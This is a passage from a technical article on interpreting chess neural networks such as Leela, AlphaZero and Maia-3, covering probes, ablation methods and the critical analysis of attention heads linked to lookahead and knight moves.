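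It works in two steps. Let t_1 and t_3 be the target squares of the first and third moves, and s_3 the square that the third move starts from:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

$$\Pr(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U'^\top V' h_{t_3} + c'\big)$$

The first step takes t_1 from Leela's policy. Jenner and colleagues trained the steps separately, giving the second step the true t_3 as input, but at test time the second step uses the first step's prediction. They modelled the probe on head L12H12, whose attention often links the same two target squares. They could read t_3 from the query-key part of that head's score, without the term that smolgen adds.

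Accuracy on the target square mostly rises through the layers and peaks at 92% (± 1) after layer 12. On a randomly initialised copy of Leela, the same kind of probe reaches 15% (± 2). The 92% is for the target square alone, the first of the two steps, although the paper's abstract describes it as accuracy at predicting the move.

The result holds for a heavily filtered set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 from Lichess and kept 22,500, using 70% to train the probe and 30% to test it. A puzzle stayed in only if:

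- Leela gave at least 50% to each of the player's moves in the principal variation;
- a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of those moves more than 10%;
- the smaller network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

The last condition makes the third move predictable, since it would otherwise depend on the opponent's reply. The filters also raise the share of sacrifices. The first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the originals. The results are weaker when the squares differ.

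The second condition makes it less likely that the probe relies only on crude cues. If "look for a capture or a check" were enough to find the third move, the smaller network would probably have given that move more than 10% probability. The probe could still have learned regularities peculiar to these puzzles, such as where a mating move tends to land after a sacrifice. The probe on the random copy could have learned them too, but the copy's scrambled states may have hidden them. Limiting the probe to legal third moves and comparing it with a baseline that has the usual tactical cues would measure how much it relies on such regularities.

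There is good evidence that Leela's residual stream contains the player's next move in these positions. The same evidence is weaker on preference, because only puzzles that Leela gets wrong could distinguish the move it prefers from the best line.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Earlier work probed chess networks for concepts that human players use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studied DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network has 20 convolutional blocks and no attention heads, so the results are evidence about when and where a network represents a fact, but not about attention heads.

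They used sparse linear probes. For activations z_d after block d and a concept with value c, the probe minimises its squared error plus a penalty that pushes most weights to zero:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \big(w^\top z_d - c\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The researchers used logistic regression for yes-or-no concepts. The concepts included the components of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional engine, and 116 that they coded themselves. Some follow directly from the rules, such as whether the player is in check or has a pawn pinned to the king. Others are tactical facts, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move.

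For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly with depth and usually levelled off by about block 10. McGrath and colleagues compared these results with probes on the raw input, on a network with random weights and on random labels, so the rise reflects what the network learned. They conclude that the later blocks either select moves or compute something outside their list of concepts.

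Some concepts, such as Stockfish's score for threats, became easier for a probe to read as AlphaZero got stronger and then harder again, perhaps because the network had developed its own way of judging threats. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher's definition differs from the network's. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later searched AlphaZero for concepts without using human labels and had four leading grandmasters study example positions.

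McGrath and colleagues trained a probe to predict Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations, then looked at the positions where it was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe's score was much more favorable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. The activations may have already reflected the coming capture. If so, a probe for a fact about the current board can also pick up the network's predictions about the next moves.

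### Information the network doesn't use

More recent work shows that a model does not necessarily use a fact that a probe can read from it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe by rewarding correct moves, and probed them before and after training. In their best model, a linear probe for legality had an AUC of 1.00 both times. A probe for the strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a threat the player must block, had an AUC of 0.686 before training and 0.684 after, although training raised the share of optimal moves from 8% to over 70%.

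These results don't establish that the model represents rules and not strategy. A board is "legal" here if it could arise in a real game, and many illegal boards have the wrong number of Xs and Os, so a probe could detect them from the counts. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that the counts partly explain the result. They also shuffled the labels 999 times, and no shuffled probe for any property exceeded 0.61, but this rules out only memorising, not counting. The model may also work out strategy later, since Nagar and Tan read the activations at the end of the prompt, before it writes out its reasoning.

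The experiments show that the models contain information they don't act on. Given an impossible board, the models went on proposing ordinary moves, though training had not rewarded them for flagging such boards. A probe could also read perfectly whose turn it was, but pushing the model's state along the direction for "X to move" or "O to move" never made it switch to the other player's moves.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a more general test, which erases a property from the network's state and reruns the rest of the network. They train a linear probe with weight matrix W, remove the directions it uses, and repeat with a new probe until none does better than always guessing the most common answer. Each round replaces the state h with:

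$$h' = \big(I - W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W\big)\, h$$

They tried this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from context. The table gives results for its final states when the word to be predicted is visible in the input. In that setting, BERT predicts about 94% of words correctly when nothing is erased.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after erasing it | After erasing as many random directions |
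|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can easily read from BERT whether a word starts a phrase, but erasing this information does no harm when the word is visible. When the word is hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing it lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 points for erasing random directions. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how readable a property was and how much erasing it mattered, though six is a small number for such a test.

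The last row shows one of the side effects of erasure. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 at random was almost as destructive. Elazar and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

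In chess, erasing "the network favours this move" would probably also erase some of "this move is a capture". Erasing legality can remove too little, since later layers can recompute it from the board, so unchanged play wouldn't prove that the network doesn't use it. Leela's mask would also hide any new illegal moves, so a researcher would have to look at the raw logits.

To test a knight head for preference, a researcher could train a probe to predict from the head's output which of the eight knight moves the network favours. The researcher would then erase the directions the probe uses and check that a legality probe still works. If the network's preference for that move over the other legal moves weakens more than it does after erasing random directions, the network was using that information. But each round of training and erasing can remove up to eight directions, and a Leela head's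 output has only 32. Four rounds may therefore erase the entire output, which is the same as ablating the whole head.

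## What can ablation settle?

A probe can show that a head's output contains a fact, but not that the network uses it. Ablation tests this by removing or replacing part of the head's contribution and running the rest of the network. The conclusion depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing part and how they measure the effect.

### What goes in the head's place

The simplest replacement is nothing at all. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this with a gate ξ for each head h, which is normally 1:

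$$a_i = \sum_h \xi_h\, o_i^{(h)}$$

Here a_i is what a whole attention layer adds to square i. Setting one head's gate to 0, called zero ablation, removes that head's output from the residual stream, so no later layer receives it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most removals made little difference.

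Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs. To see what this leaves behind, split the output in position x into the average for square i and a part that varies:

$$o_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only δ, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for language models. In chess this difference bears directly on rules. A knight's moves on an empty board are the same in every position, so a head that writes only this information does so through μ, and mean ablation leaves it untouched. Occupied squares, pins and the network's favourite move all vary, so they belong to δ. (The researcher has to average each square separately, since a single average over all 64 would also remove the difference between d4 and g1.)

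A head that matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation is therefore a candidate for encoding bare movement, but μ may also be a constant that later layers rely on for reasons unrelated to movement. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives Neel Nanda's example of a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Deleting the 100 could wreck the model's output even though the 100 contains no information about the input.

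Resampled ablation replaces the head's output with its output from a different, randomly chosen position. The replacement is realistic but belongs to the wrong game. Activation patching is more selective because it takes the replacement from a matched position.

An intervention can also reach inside the head. Zeroing one attention weight α_ij removes a single term, α_ij x_j W^V W^O, from what the head writes at square i and leaves the other 63 squares alone. A researcher can also keep the whole pattern and change what the head reads through it, by taking the weights from position x and the square states from another position x′:

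$$o_i' = \Big( \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}(x)\; x_j'\, W^V \Big) W^O$$

| Intervention | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Does the network need anything this head writes? |
| Mean ablation | Does it need the part that varies with the position? |
| Resampled ablation | How much harm does an output from the wrong position do? |
| Patching from a matched position | Does the output carry this one difference, such as the pin? |
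| Zeroing one attention entry | Does the link between these two squares matter? |
| Fixed pattern, different contents | Does the effect depend on what the head finds on the squares it reads? |

The last intervention suits piece movement heads especially well. If a knight head's effect on the policy changes a lot while its attention pattern stays fixed, the knight shape can't fully explain what the head does.

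### One fall in probability, two kinds of damage

After the ablation, most researchers look at what happened to the probability of one move, m. That number mixes legality with preference. Let L be the set of legal moves, and compute all probabilities before the program masks illegal moves. Then:

$$\log P(m) = \log P(L) + \log P(m \mid L)$$

P(L) is the total probability the network gives to legal moves, and P(m | L) is the share of that total that goes to m. Here is an invented example with two different ablations:

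| | P(L) | P(m given L) | P(m) | Change in log P(L) | Change in log P(m given L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.69 | | |
| Ablation A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.41 | −0.49 | −0.03 |
| Ablation B | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.41 | −0.01 | −0.51 |

P(m) falls from 0.69 to 0.41 in both ablations. Ablation A damaged the rule, because illegal moves now take 40% of the probability while the choice among legal moves has hardly changed. Ablation B damaged the preference. P(m) alone can't distinguish the two. Measuring the policy only after masking illegal moves gives just the middle column, which makes ablation A look nearly harmless.

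The legality term has a ceiling that can hide real damage. Suppose the intact network gives legal moves 99.99% of the probability, and an ablation multiplies the odds of an illegal move by 20. P(L) is still 99.8%, and log P(L) falls by only 0.002. Measured in log odds, log(P(L) / (1 − P(L))), legality falls by 3.

#### When the split misleads

The split is least useful when training never penalised illegal moves. If we subtract 4 from the logit of every legal move in a network trained with a mask, the choice among legal moves and the training loss stay the same, but a P(L) of 98% drops to 47%. Training therefore doesn't hold P(L) at any particular value, and an ablation that lowers it may not have damaged anything the network uses. This applies to Leela. For Maia-3, where it is unclear whether training used a mask, a sensible first step would be to compute P(L) in the intact network. A value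 close to 1 over thousands of positions would suggest that training did penalise illegal moves and that the test is worth running.

A second failure can occur in any network. P(L) detects damage that makes illegal moves look legal, but a damaged rule can also make legal moves look illegal. In the earlier example, the knight on d4 has six legal moves that share 80% of the legal total, with 70% on e6 and 5% on c6. Suppose an ablation removes the information that a knight can move from d4, and the logits of all six moves drop by 2. Knight to e6 falls from 70% to 31% of the legal total, while P(L) falls only from 98% to 94%. The split records this as damage to preference, even though e6 is still exactly 14 times as probable as c6.

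Similarly, when Singh and colleagues ablated an Othello network that had no preferences to damage, legal moves became less probable but nearly always still ranked above illegal ones.

The ratio between two legal moves of the same piece gets around both problems:

$$\log \frac{P(e6)}{P(c6)} = \ell_{d4 \to e6} - \ell_{d4 \to c6}$$

The ratio between the probabilities of two legal moves doesn't depend on the illegal moves, so it is the same whether or not those are masked. Suppose the network favors e6 over another legal move by 14 to 1. If the ablation lowers both moves' logits equally, the ratio stays at 14 to 1 and the head's effect is rule-like. If it lowers only e6's logit, by 2, the ratio drops to about 1.9 to 1.

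Even a changed ratio doesn't prove that the head encodes a preference. A head might only mark squares that an enemy pawn attacks. If b5 is one of those squares, removing the head would increase the network's preference for moving the knight there, so the ratio of e6 to b5 would fall, even though the head supplied only a fact about the board. Ablation identifies which part of the output depends on a head, but a head can influence preference by supplying a rule.

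### One attention weight in Leela

One striking ablation result in chess concerns a single attention entry in Leela's head L12H12. Jenner and colleagues first replaced each head's output with its output on a slightly altered board, and L12H12 had a much larger average effect than any other head. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest attention entry in L12H12 has the first move's target square as the query and the third move's target square as the key. In the puzzle that ends with a rook mating on h4, for example, the query is g6 and the key is h4.

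Zeroing this entry, one of about 1.5 million attention entries in Leela, cuts the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together has a much smaller effect. This comparison is a good control because, if the drop came simply from missing attention, the far bigger disturbance to the same head should have done more harm.

The result reverses in the minority of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. There, the 4,095 other entries matter more than the single entry. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may serve a different function in these puzzles, though probably a less important one, since patching the head also has much less effect.

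Because of Leela's mask, these log odds give no information about P(L), but they show that the link affects the choice among legal moves. The link could be part of a preference or a tactical fact on which the preference depends. Ablating L12H12 also lowers the log odds of winning from Leela's value head by 0.49, an effect about as large as the one on the move. The value head doesn't choose moves, so the information seems useful for judging the position as well as for choosing a move, which hints that the link is a tactical fact.

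### Piece movement heads

Evaluating a line that ends with a rook on h4 requires working out what the rook would attack from there, which depends on how rooks move. Jenner and colleagues tested whether rook heads help with this. In each puzzle, they selected the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move and zeroed every attention entry through which those heads read from the move's target square, except the entry linking it to the square the piece comes from. They kept that entry so that the network could still process the move itself but not its consequences. For a rook, they zeroed 63 entries in each of the 29 rook heads, or 1,827 in all.

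They used only puzzles whose solution continues beyond the third move, so that there was something left to analyse. In 60% of these, the log odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5. Two controls had little effect:

- zeroing the entries from the same square in the heads for other piece types;
- zeroing entries from a random square in the heads for the right piece type.

The first control is more convincing. There are more knight and bishop heads than rook heads, so when the third move is a rook move, a general disturbance at that square should have done at least as much harm when the knight and bishop heads were ablated as when the rook heads were. The random square is a weaker control, since most squares matter little in a tactical puzzle. A stronger one would have ablated the matching heads at another busy square, such as the target of the first move.

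These heads have rule-like patterns, and in this experiment the piece has not yet reached the square in question. Yet ablating the heads changes which legal move Leela favours. A head with a rule-like pattern can therefore help evaluate a move, and a researcher who labelled these heads "preference heads" because ablating them damaged the preference would have mislabelled all of them.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the "rule" is anything more than movement on an empty board. Jenner and colleagues also excluded heads for kings, queens and pawns. They found at most a handful of queen heads and suspect that Leela handles queens mainly by combining rook and bishop heads. They also expect piece movement heads to have many simpler uses unrelated to looking ahead.

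### Longer lines and different positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to lines of five and seven moves in the same version of Leela. It labels lines by where the moves land, giving each new target square the next number. The line with a knight to g6, a pawn taking on g6 and a rook to h4 is "112", while a line whose three moves all land on different squares is "123".

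Sorting the puzzles this way shows that Jenner and colleagues' averages combine quite different cases. In lines with the pattern 112, L12H12 matters more than any other head, and patching it lowers the log odds of the correct move by an average of 0.73. In lines with the pattern 111, where every move lands on the same square, L11H10 and L11H13 respond more strongly. No single head stands out in lines with the patterns 122 and 123.

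Cruz then zeroed individual attention weights. L12H12 also links the first target square to the target of the fifth move in some five-move lines, with a small effect for the seventh move in some seven-move lines. The pattern of squares seems to matter more than the move number. The link is strongest when the opponent has just landed on the player's square and the player then goes elsewhere, weaker when three successive moves land on three different squares, and absent when the player follows the opponent to the same square. This holds for most groups of puzzles, but the 12334 lines don't fit, and in 12344 lines L12H12 appears to do something else.

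The role of each head also depends on whether the line ends in checkmate. L12H12 accounts for more of the effect when it does, while L12H17 is more active when it doesn't. L12H17 has a similar role to L12H12 in some five-move lines but hardly matters in three-move ones. Conclusions about either head from one kind of puzzle might therefore not apply to another.

Some of Cruz's results help separate the best line from the line that Leela prefers. In puzzles where Leela prefers a different move, L12H12 still links the squares of the best line if they form the right pattern. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Where both lines had the right pattern, the head linked squares within each line but not between the two lines.

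Like Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, this suggests that the head tracks promising lines rather than copying the network's final choice. It isn't proof, because 30% is still a substantial probability for Leela to assign to a move. A stronger test would use lines that an engine rates highly but Leela almost never plays. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

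The results for L11H10 and L11H13 depend heavily on the choice of intervention. Patching these heads has an effect in some puzzles, but zeroing their individual attention weights does very little. Cruz takes this to mean that their contribution is subtle or indirect, though there are also more mundane explanations. Patching replaces a head's whole output, while the ablation removes one link at a time, so if a head gathers a little information from many squares, only patching would show an effect. Patching also inserts information from the altered board, which can itself harm performance.

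### Damage from the replacement

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways an ablation can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model was using, and only this harm measures how important the component was. Spoofing inserts information that is false or that conflicts with what the rest of the model has computed, so later layers receive combinations that never occurred in training.

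Their remedy is to replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and the loss measures the difference between them. A constant contains no information about the input, so every choice of a removes all the information the component carried about it. Any extra harm from zero, mean or resampled ablation must come from spoofing.

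Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out who received an object. For the median component, the optimal constant caused 11.1% of the harm that zero ablation did, 33.0% of the harm from mean ablation and 17.7% of the harm from resampling. By these figures, nearly nine-tenths of the harm from zero-ablating a typical component has nothing to do with lost information.

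Zero ablation may distort results less for the heads people care about than for the median component. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads that matter most for school mathematics problems lowered a language model's score by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%, with a spread almost as large. The mathematics heads were selected for their large effects, whereas a median component does little, so spoofing can easily account for most of the harm from removing it.

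Mean ablation isn't always better than zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive because a pruned model had to keep more components to work. But in preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. That paper kept zero ablation and concluded only what the method supports, that the model needs the heads in the sense that it does badly when they are removed completely.

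In chess, a small effect from zero ablation is fairly good evidence that the network can do without a head, but a large effect needs a control. The control should match the intervention in meaning as well as size. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies another chess transformer, with 270 million parameters. A linear probe could read whether a piece was pinned to its king, and shifting the model's activations along the pin direction changed its estimate of the position. But an equally large shift along the direction for a king merely standing in line with an enemy long-range piece had an even bigger effect, though the two directions were nearly at right angles. Comparing the pin direction only with random directions would have made the case for pins look much stronger than it was.

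### Compensation by other heads

Ablation can also underestimate a head's importance. Later layers take the altered residual stream as input and may compensate for the missing output, an effect called self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of knight to e6, and a later head adds 1.5 only when the first head's contribution is absent. Removing the first head then lowers the logit by just 0.5, so the head looks unimportant.

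One way to check for compensation is to separate the head's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the head contributes to the final state without going through later layers. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of language model heads that continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", measures it by subtracting the head's output from the final state and adding the ablated output. In the example above, the direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 0.5, which shows that later layers compensate for the ablation.

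This is harder to do in Leela. After each attention and feed-forward step, LayerNorm rescales the whole residual stream at each square, so the head's contribution has changed size by the end. Jenner and colleagues note that this rescaling makes some interpretability techniques difficult to apply.

Another option is to freeze the attention patterns. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) runs each input twice, recording all the attention weights the first time and reusing them while ablating a head the second time. Later heads can't shift their attention in response to the ablation, although the information they receive can still change. Its results were similar with and without freezing. In a chess network, a difference between the two would suggest that the ablated head helps determine where later heads attend.

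Heads can also be redundant without reacting to each other. If two knight heads write the same information and either is enough, removing one has no effect, but removing both has a large effect. Testing every pair of Leela's heads would take 64,620 ablations per position, and redundancy could involve more than two heads. Grouping heads by their patterns makes the search manageable, which is a good reason to trust Jenner and colleagues' experiment on piece movement heads more than a search one head at a time. When the researchers patched heads individually, none of the piece movement heads stood out like L12H12, but intervening on a whole type had a large effect. Redundancy is a plausible explanation, but the two experiments differ in other ways, so it isn't established.

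### Logits and ranks

Even with a clean intervention, how large an effect looks depends on the scale used to measure it. A fall of 1.5 in log odds lowers a probability of 90% only to 67%, which still leaves the move as the network's first choice. Jenner and colleagues kept puzzles in which Leela gave the correct move a probability of at least 50%, so the large effects they report in 60% of puzzles don't show how often Leela would have played something else.

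Counting how often the top move changes answers that question but has the opposite weakness. A move that leads by 4 logits can lose 3 and stay first, while a tiny change can displace a move that leads by 0.1. The count also depends on how the other moves' logits change. Litman removed single heads from one layer of the smallest Maia-3 model in 100 positions with a knight fork. Removing one head lowered the fork's logit by an average of 2.94 and displaced the fork from first place in 62 positions. No other removal lowered the logit by more than 0.14 on average, yet the fork still lost first place in as many as 11 positions when one of these other heads was removed. The fork's logit may have fallen further in those positions than the average shows, or the ablation may have raised a rival move's logit.

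In the case study on pins, the two kinds of measure led to different conclusions. The model sorts its estimate of the winning chances into a series of buckets. Shifting its activations along the pin direction often moved the estimate into a different bucket but rarely changed the move it recommended.

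## What did the tests of one knight-pattern head in Maia-3 find?

The head whose removal lowered the logits for knight forks by 2.94 is L5H5, in the smallest Maia-3 model. Monroe and colleagues report that this model has about 5 million parameters and 8 layers, and the sizes they list imply 8 heads per layer. Layer numbers start at 0, so L5H5 is in the sixth layer.

Litman studied the head in a three-part series of forum posts in 2026. He first thought it was a fork detector but ended up calling it a "knight move auditor". The early test results fit several descriptions of the head, and only the later ones distinguished between them.

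### Where a fork becomes visible

Litman started with 500 positions from Lichess games. In each, a knight move forks the enemy king and queen, captures nothing and leaves the knight safe from immediate capture. He set the rating input to 2700, applied the logit lens at 18 points from the input to the final state, and recorded where the fork's logit first passed 2.5.

In 92% of cases this happened just after layer 5's attention. For the network's second-best move, the figure was only 18%, and Litman took the difference as strong evidence against the idea that layer 5 is simply where the network settles on good moves. But a second-best move usually ends with a lower logit than the best one, so it may pass a fixed threshold later even if the same layers build up both logits. In his later work on the 23-million-parameter model, Litman avoided this problem by setting the threshold at 75% of each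 move's final logit.

He also edited the boards to remove one threat or both while keeping the same knight move.

| What the knight move attacks | Share first passing the threshold after layer 5's attention |
|---|---|
| King and queen | 92% |
| King only | about 70% |
| Queen only | 32% |
| Neither | 6% |

The moves that attacked only the king were still the network's first choice in 34% of positions. Litman argued that if layer 5 were merely where first choices become visible, only about 34% of these moves should pass the threshold there. A fairer estimate also counts other moves that pass. If 92% of first choices and 18% of other moves pass, the expected share is 0.34 × 92% + 0.66 × 18%, or about 43%. The observed 70% is well above that, so his argument still holds. He tentatively concluded that layer 5 resolves forcing moves, which demand an immediate reply, and that a fork is the clearest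 example.

The same four boards allow a test of whether the network treats a fork as more than two separate threats:

$$I = \ell_{\text{fork}} - \ell_{\text{king only}} - \ell_{\text{queen only}} + \ell_{\text{neither}}$$

I is zero if the two threats add up, but it should be positive from the first component that responds specifically to the combination onward. Litman found that I stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 logits only near the end. This was already evidence against a dedicated fork detector in layer 5, although the logit lens could have missed one that stores its result in a form the output head doesn't read.

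### A head shaped like a knight's move

In the example position from the first two posts, a black knight on e4 moves to f2, where it attacks the white king on h1 and the queen on d3. The move is also checkmate, so it isn't a typical fork. From e4, L5H5 puts 23.8% of its attention on f2, about 15 times what an even spread would give. No other head in the layer puts nearly as much attention on f2 from e4.

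The geometric part of the head, GAB, has almost exactly the shape of a knight's move. From f2, it adds 3.05 to the attention score for the queen's square and 3.39 to the score for the king's, while the dot-product part adds 0.62 and 1.45. After exponentiation, geometry multiplies the attention to those squares by about 21 and 30, compared with 1.9 and 4.3 for the dot product. (The baseline is a square that scores zero on both parts.)

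This suggests how such a head might affect moves to f2. The logit of a move to f2 depends partly on f2's final state, and a head that reads from the squares a knight's move away can bring f2 information about what a knight would attack from there. The attention pattern would then follow the knight's movement rule even if the network used the information to choose a move.

Litman's ablation shows that knight forks depend on the head. The fall of 2.94 logits is an average over 100 forks, with a standard deviation of 1.27. The third post and *One attention head carries knight forks*, a demonstration of Litman's software, give the fall as 2.78, a difference small enough to come from a different sample of forks. When Litman removed each head in turn on 300 forks, L5H5 again had by far the largest effect.

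The network relies on this head for knight forks. But the move Litman measured was always a knight move, so the head could be a fork detector, a head for forcing moves, or one that supports knight moves of any kind. Litman pointed out this confound at the end of the second post.

### Pawn forks and empty threats

In *Fork around and find out part 3*, Litman reports each effect as the logit without the head minus the logit with it:

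$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{ablated}} - \ell_{\text{intact}}$$

A negative Δ means removing the head lowers the move's logit, so the head was supporting the move. A positive Δ means the head was suppressing it.

Across 250 pawn forks of king and queen, the average Δ was +0.10. The tactic is the same as before and still gives check, so a detector for forks or forcing moves in general should have had a large effect here too. Removing each head in turn on 300 pawn forks revealed no dominant head like L5H5.

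So the head has something to do with knights. If it only encoded how knights move, it should treat all knight moves alike. To test this, Litman collected knight moves that make an empty threat, meaning that the attacked piece is well defended, of little value, or able to move away. He used 400 moves for each type of attacked piece.

| Piece attacked | Δ (± standard error) | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|
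| Queen | +0.56 ± 0.03 | Suppresses |
| Rook | +0.13 ± 0.02 | Suppresses slightly |
| Bishop | −0.01 ± 0.02 | None |
| Pawn | −0.11 ± 0.03 | Supports slightly |

All 1,600 are legal knight moves, but the effect differs between groups by up to 0.67 logits. So the head's output reflects more than how knights move or which moves are legal.

L5H5 suppresses empty attacks most strongly when the target is a queen. If its output depended only on whether a valuable piece stands a knight's move from the landing square, we'd expect it to support attacks on queens the most. Its output must also depend on something else, perhaps information from earlier layers about whether the threat is real.

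Litman shows one position with a genuine threat to the queen and no fork, in which Δ is −1.13. He contrasts this with the +0.56 for empty threats and concludes that the head's support grows with the value of the real threat. But this compares one position with an average over 400 positions. Sorting genuine threats by the attacked piece, as he did for empty ones, would be a more convincing test.

### Good, bad, quiet and attacking moves

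Litman's last test sorted knight moves by how the network's policy rated them and by whether they make a threat. A "good" move is the policy's first choice, and a "bad" move has a low rank and a probability of at most 2%. An "attacking" move creates a new attack on a piece that is undefended or worth more than the knight, and a "quiet" move creates no new attack. He left out captures, promotions, checks and blunders.

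| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | −0.30 ± 0.03 | +0.78 ± 0.06 |
| Attacking | −0.67 ± 0.04 | +0.27 ± 0.07 |

The head supports both kinds of good move and suppresses both kinds of bad one. It most strongly suppresses moves that are both bad and quiet, which Litman calls pointless, such as moving a knight away from a strong central square for no reason. He concludes that L5H5 grades knight moves by the threats they create, and that its most distinctive role is to suppress pointless moves. He compares this to Adriaan de Groot's research on chess masters, who seem to stand out less for deep calculation than for quickly dismissing bad moves, but he doesn't claim that the mechanism is the same.

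Litman emphasises that the head suppresses pointless moves 2.93 times as strongly as bad attacking ones, but that ratio exaggerates how special pointless moves are. The choice between knight moves depends only on the differences between the head's effects on them. If the head gave every knight move an extra 0.2 logits, the two values would become +0.58 and +0.07, a ratio of about eight, but the difference between them would stay the same.

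Bad moves have a higher Δ than good ones, by 1.08 among quiet moves and 0.94 among attacking moves. Quiet moves have a higher Δ than attacking ones, by 0.37 among good moves and 0.51 among bad moves. In each comparison the two gaps differ by 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.11, so the table is consistent with two separate effects that add together. These effects could explain why pointless moves, which are both bad and quiet, have the highest Δ, without the head responding specially to the combination.

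The two tests' definitions also overlap. In this test, a knight's attack on a defended queen counts as a genuine threat because the queen is worth more than the knight, but in the test of empty threats, an attack on a defended piece can count as empty. Litman says that his criteria for selecting moves could be improved and that every result depends on them.

### A head that only seems to have good taste

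The larger problem is that the labels "good" and "bad" come from the network's own policy, which L5H5 helps to produce. Even a head with random output would therefore seem to support good moves and suppress bad ones.

Let a be the head's contribution, which is −Δ, and let b be the move's logit without the head. Then ℓ = a + b by definition, even though the policy head multiplies two vectors and later layers respond to the missing output. Let k be the head's share of the variance, Var(a)/(Var(a) + Var(b)). If a and b are uncorrelated across moves, the difference in the head's average contribution between good and bad moves is roughly:

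$$E[a \mid \text{good}] - E[a \mid \text{bad}] \approx k\,\big(\bar\ell_{\text{good}} - \bar\ell_{\text{bad}}\big)$$

Selection could explain about a fifth of L5H5's observed gap of 1.08 logits or nearly all of it, depending on how much the head's contribution varies. The tests of empty threats give a rough idea of that variation. With 400 moves per group, standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03 correspond to standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 logits. These estimates assume that knight-move logits have a standard deviation of 2.5 and that good moves score 4 logits above bad ones on average, though both numbers are guesses. With a standard deviation of 0.6 for the head, k is about 0.06, and selection would produce a gap of 0.23 logits. With the standard deviation of 1.27 that Litman found among forks, the gap would be 1.03.

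The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because the four groups exclude checks and therefore forks of the king. On these assumptions, selection explains some, but not most, of the gap between good and bad moves. Knowing the number of moves in each group would allow a better estimate of the spread, but Litman doesn't give it.

Selection has much more trouble with the other findings:

- **Knight and pawn forks.** Litman chose both by what the move attacks. Maia-3 predicts human moves and the knight forks came from games in which someone played them, so they probably have high logits, and some selection may have occurred indirectly. But even the larger spread predicts only about 1 logit of support for a move 4 logits above average, far less than 2.94. Random contributions would also support pawn forks, unless they were much smaller for pawn moves, and in that case the head would still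 be distinguishing between pieces.
- **Empty threats.** The groups differ in which piece the knight attacks, and the policy played no direct part in sorting them. If the head's contributions were random, their average should be about the same in every group.
- **Quiet and attacking moves.** Both kinds had to meet the same policy criteria. Selection could still contribute if, for example, the network is more confident in its first choice when that move is an attack.

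The results about knights and threats, which are facts about the board, therefore hold up best against this objection. The objection is most serious for the contrast between good and bad moves, which is also the most direct evidence of preference.

### Labels from an outside engine

A researcher could test whether the head tracks move quality by using a strong engine such as Stockfish to label knight moves, without looking at Maia-3's policy. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* lists the ability to get ground truth from an engine for any position as one advantage of studying chess. A knight move could count as good if the engine rates it nearly equal to the best move, and bad if it loses at least half a pawn's worth of advantage. A head with random contributions would have the same average effect on both groups. If there were still a gap,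 it would show that the head's contribution correlates with real quality, or with tactical facts that make moves good.

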